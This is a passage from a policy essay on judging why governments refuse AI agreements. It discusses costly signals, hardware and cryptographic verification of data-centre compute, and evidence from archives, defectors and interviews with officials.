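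Yoder adds that rising states have a strong reason to behave well while they are weak, since bad behaviour might provoke a stronger state into holding them back. He gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when American observers could see that it was cooperating but knew that a hostile China would have done the same. They would have the same difficulty judging China's intentions if it accepted limits on AI now.

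China's acceptance would reveal more if it agreed to terms that hurt it even though it is behind, such as allowing foreign access to data centres that its security services use. A pause doesn't always require a large sacrifice from the country that is ahead, since a frontrunner that is almost certain to win can be careful with little risk of losing, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. A pause would therefore reveal most about a government that knew it was only narrowly ahead.

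### Verification that exposes less

New technology could let governments show that they are keeping an agreement without revealing much else. Governments would then have less reason to refuse an agreement, so we could learn more about their priorities from a refusal.

Harack and colleagues describe one way to do this. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would produce *cryptographic commitments* for all the data passing through. These are short strings of characters that identify the data without revealing it. Later, inspectors would choose some of these strings and ask for the original data. The operator would send it to a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and guard. Computers there would check that the data matched the strings, so that the operator couldn't substitute something harmless, and then test whether the work had followed the rules. The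 inspectors would see only the results of these checks.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments couldn't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They thought devices for the network might take only several months to develop, while new mechanisms inside chips would take several years to spread. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, which could be a problem for any leader who needs the generals' support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 possible mechanisms in six layers, so governments might not have to depend on any one device.

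Work since then has been encouraging but small in scale. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway for a data centre's cables that should also block hidden messages, such as those sent through the timing of signals. It wouldn't need any processor that both governments had to trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

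According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing similar methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. Amodo is describing its own business, and a test on a few racks is far from a system that covers the US and China.

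Another approach uses *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing chips that lets people run a program on private data and see only the output. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on data that each kept secret from the others. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial AI, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

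Human inspectors are available sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Unlike a human inspector, a program can be written to report only whether the rules were followed.

Better technology would remove only part of the political risk. Suppose an agreement carries a 15% chance of a coup, with 10 percentage points coming from what inspectors might learn and 5 from anger at giving up the race. If new devices cut the 10 points to 2, the total would fall to 7%, and a ruler willing to accept a 10% risk would now agree. The 5 points from anger would remain. Foreigners would also still need some physical access to check the devices, and a nationalist newspaper could describe a box on the cables as a foreign bug.

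### What a refusal at a low price means

When inspections are easier for governments to accept, acceptance is weaker evidence of willingness and refusal is stronger evidence against it. In the earlier example, 40% of willing governments and 80% of unwilling ones refused inspectors, so a refusal moved even odds to 2 to 1 against willingness. Suppose that with better technology 95% of willing governments and 70% of unwilling ones would accept. Acceptance would then move even odds to only about 1.4 to 1 in favour, but a refusal would move them to 6 to 1 against.

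In the one-leader model, the exit value hardly matters when a measure carries little political risk. Suppose a ruler has an exit value of −1 and no rival to fear, trusts the agreement to work and expects no special prize from winning. If he refuses when the risk of losing power is 15%, he might still put the danger from AI at almost 30%. If he refuses when the risk is only 1%, he must put the danger below 2%, which suggests he doesn't believe it is serious.

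Outsiders could learn more from several offers than from one. If a ruler refuses an agreement but accepts it once a foreign government offers him a reliable refuge, the obstacle was probably his prospects after leaving power. If he accepts after a convincing demonstration that an AI system can escape control, he probably hadn't believed the risk was real. His answer would be much harder to interpret if both changed at once. Governments could also agree in advance on what certain acts would mean. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends including costly signals in exercises with both allies and competitors, partly because real ones can confuse people.

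The easiest test for a government to pass may be whether it will fund tools for pacing AI development. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support such tools. A president could fund this research at almost no risk to his power, so doing it would reveal little about whether he would risk losing office to prevent a catastrophe. If he kept refusing, though, fear of losing office would be a poor explanation.

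*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments have substantial political will. Harack and colleagues say that without it, most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Cheaper verification could win over a reluctant leader, but someone must first want it enough to build it.

### Evidence from inside governments

Documents and witnesses could reveal the reasons for a refusal more directly. To be useful, they would have to show both what a leader believed about the danger and what he expected to lose by adopting a protective measure.

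| Evidence | What would suggest disbelief | What would suggest unwillingness to pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Minutes in which the leader rejects the experts' estimate of the danger | Minutes in which he accepts the estimate but refuses to sign because of what his generals or party would do | They may stay closed for decades, and he may keep his worst fears off the record |
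| Internal briefings | A serious warning that he dismisses in his notes and does nothing about | A serious warning that he acts on in private, and a report that signing could lead to a coup | A briefing alone shows what he was told, not what he believed |
| Defectors | A first-hand account of the leader mocking the danger in private | A first-hand account of him planning for the danger while worrying about rivals at home | Defectors may say what their hosts want to hear |
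| Interviews with officials | They still oppose an agreement when asked to imagine that it carries no political risk | They support it once asked to imagine that the leader's position is safe | They may misjudge the leader or protect him |

Private precautions would be especially good evidence that a leader believed the danger was real. A ruler who publicly dismissed the danger but had an emergency switch fitted to his own army's data centres would probably believe in it more than he admitted. The switch wouldn't show why he refused to sign an agreement, so we would also need to know what his security service had told him about the consequences of signing.

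Meetings with officials have been easier to arrange than access to documents. In April 2026, three American researchers and policy specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control with Chinese officials, researchers and people from industry. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they conclude that there is a basis for structured dialogue. They don't report what any official said about the size of the danger or what China's leaders would give up to reduce it. They had also gone to make a case, and people may answer an advocate differently from an interviewer.

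An interviewer could first ask how likely an official thinks an AI catastrophe is, and then ask separately which terms of an agreement would cause trouble for the leadership. The interviewer could also ask whether the official would still object if machines checked compliance instead of foreigners. Officials might speak more freely about how their colleagues would react than about their own views.

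It can also be hard to tell whether a leader doubts a danger or is unwilling to risk losing power to prevent it. A leader may talk himself out of believing in a danger when addressing it would threaten his position, as Mao perhaps did during the Great Leap Forward. Dated records could help identify such cases. If a leader's estimate of the danger from AI fell just after his security chief warned him that signing an AI agreement might cause a coup, and nothing new had been learned about AI, he probably lowered his estimate because he feared a coup.
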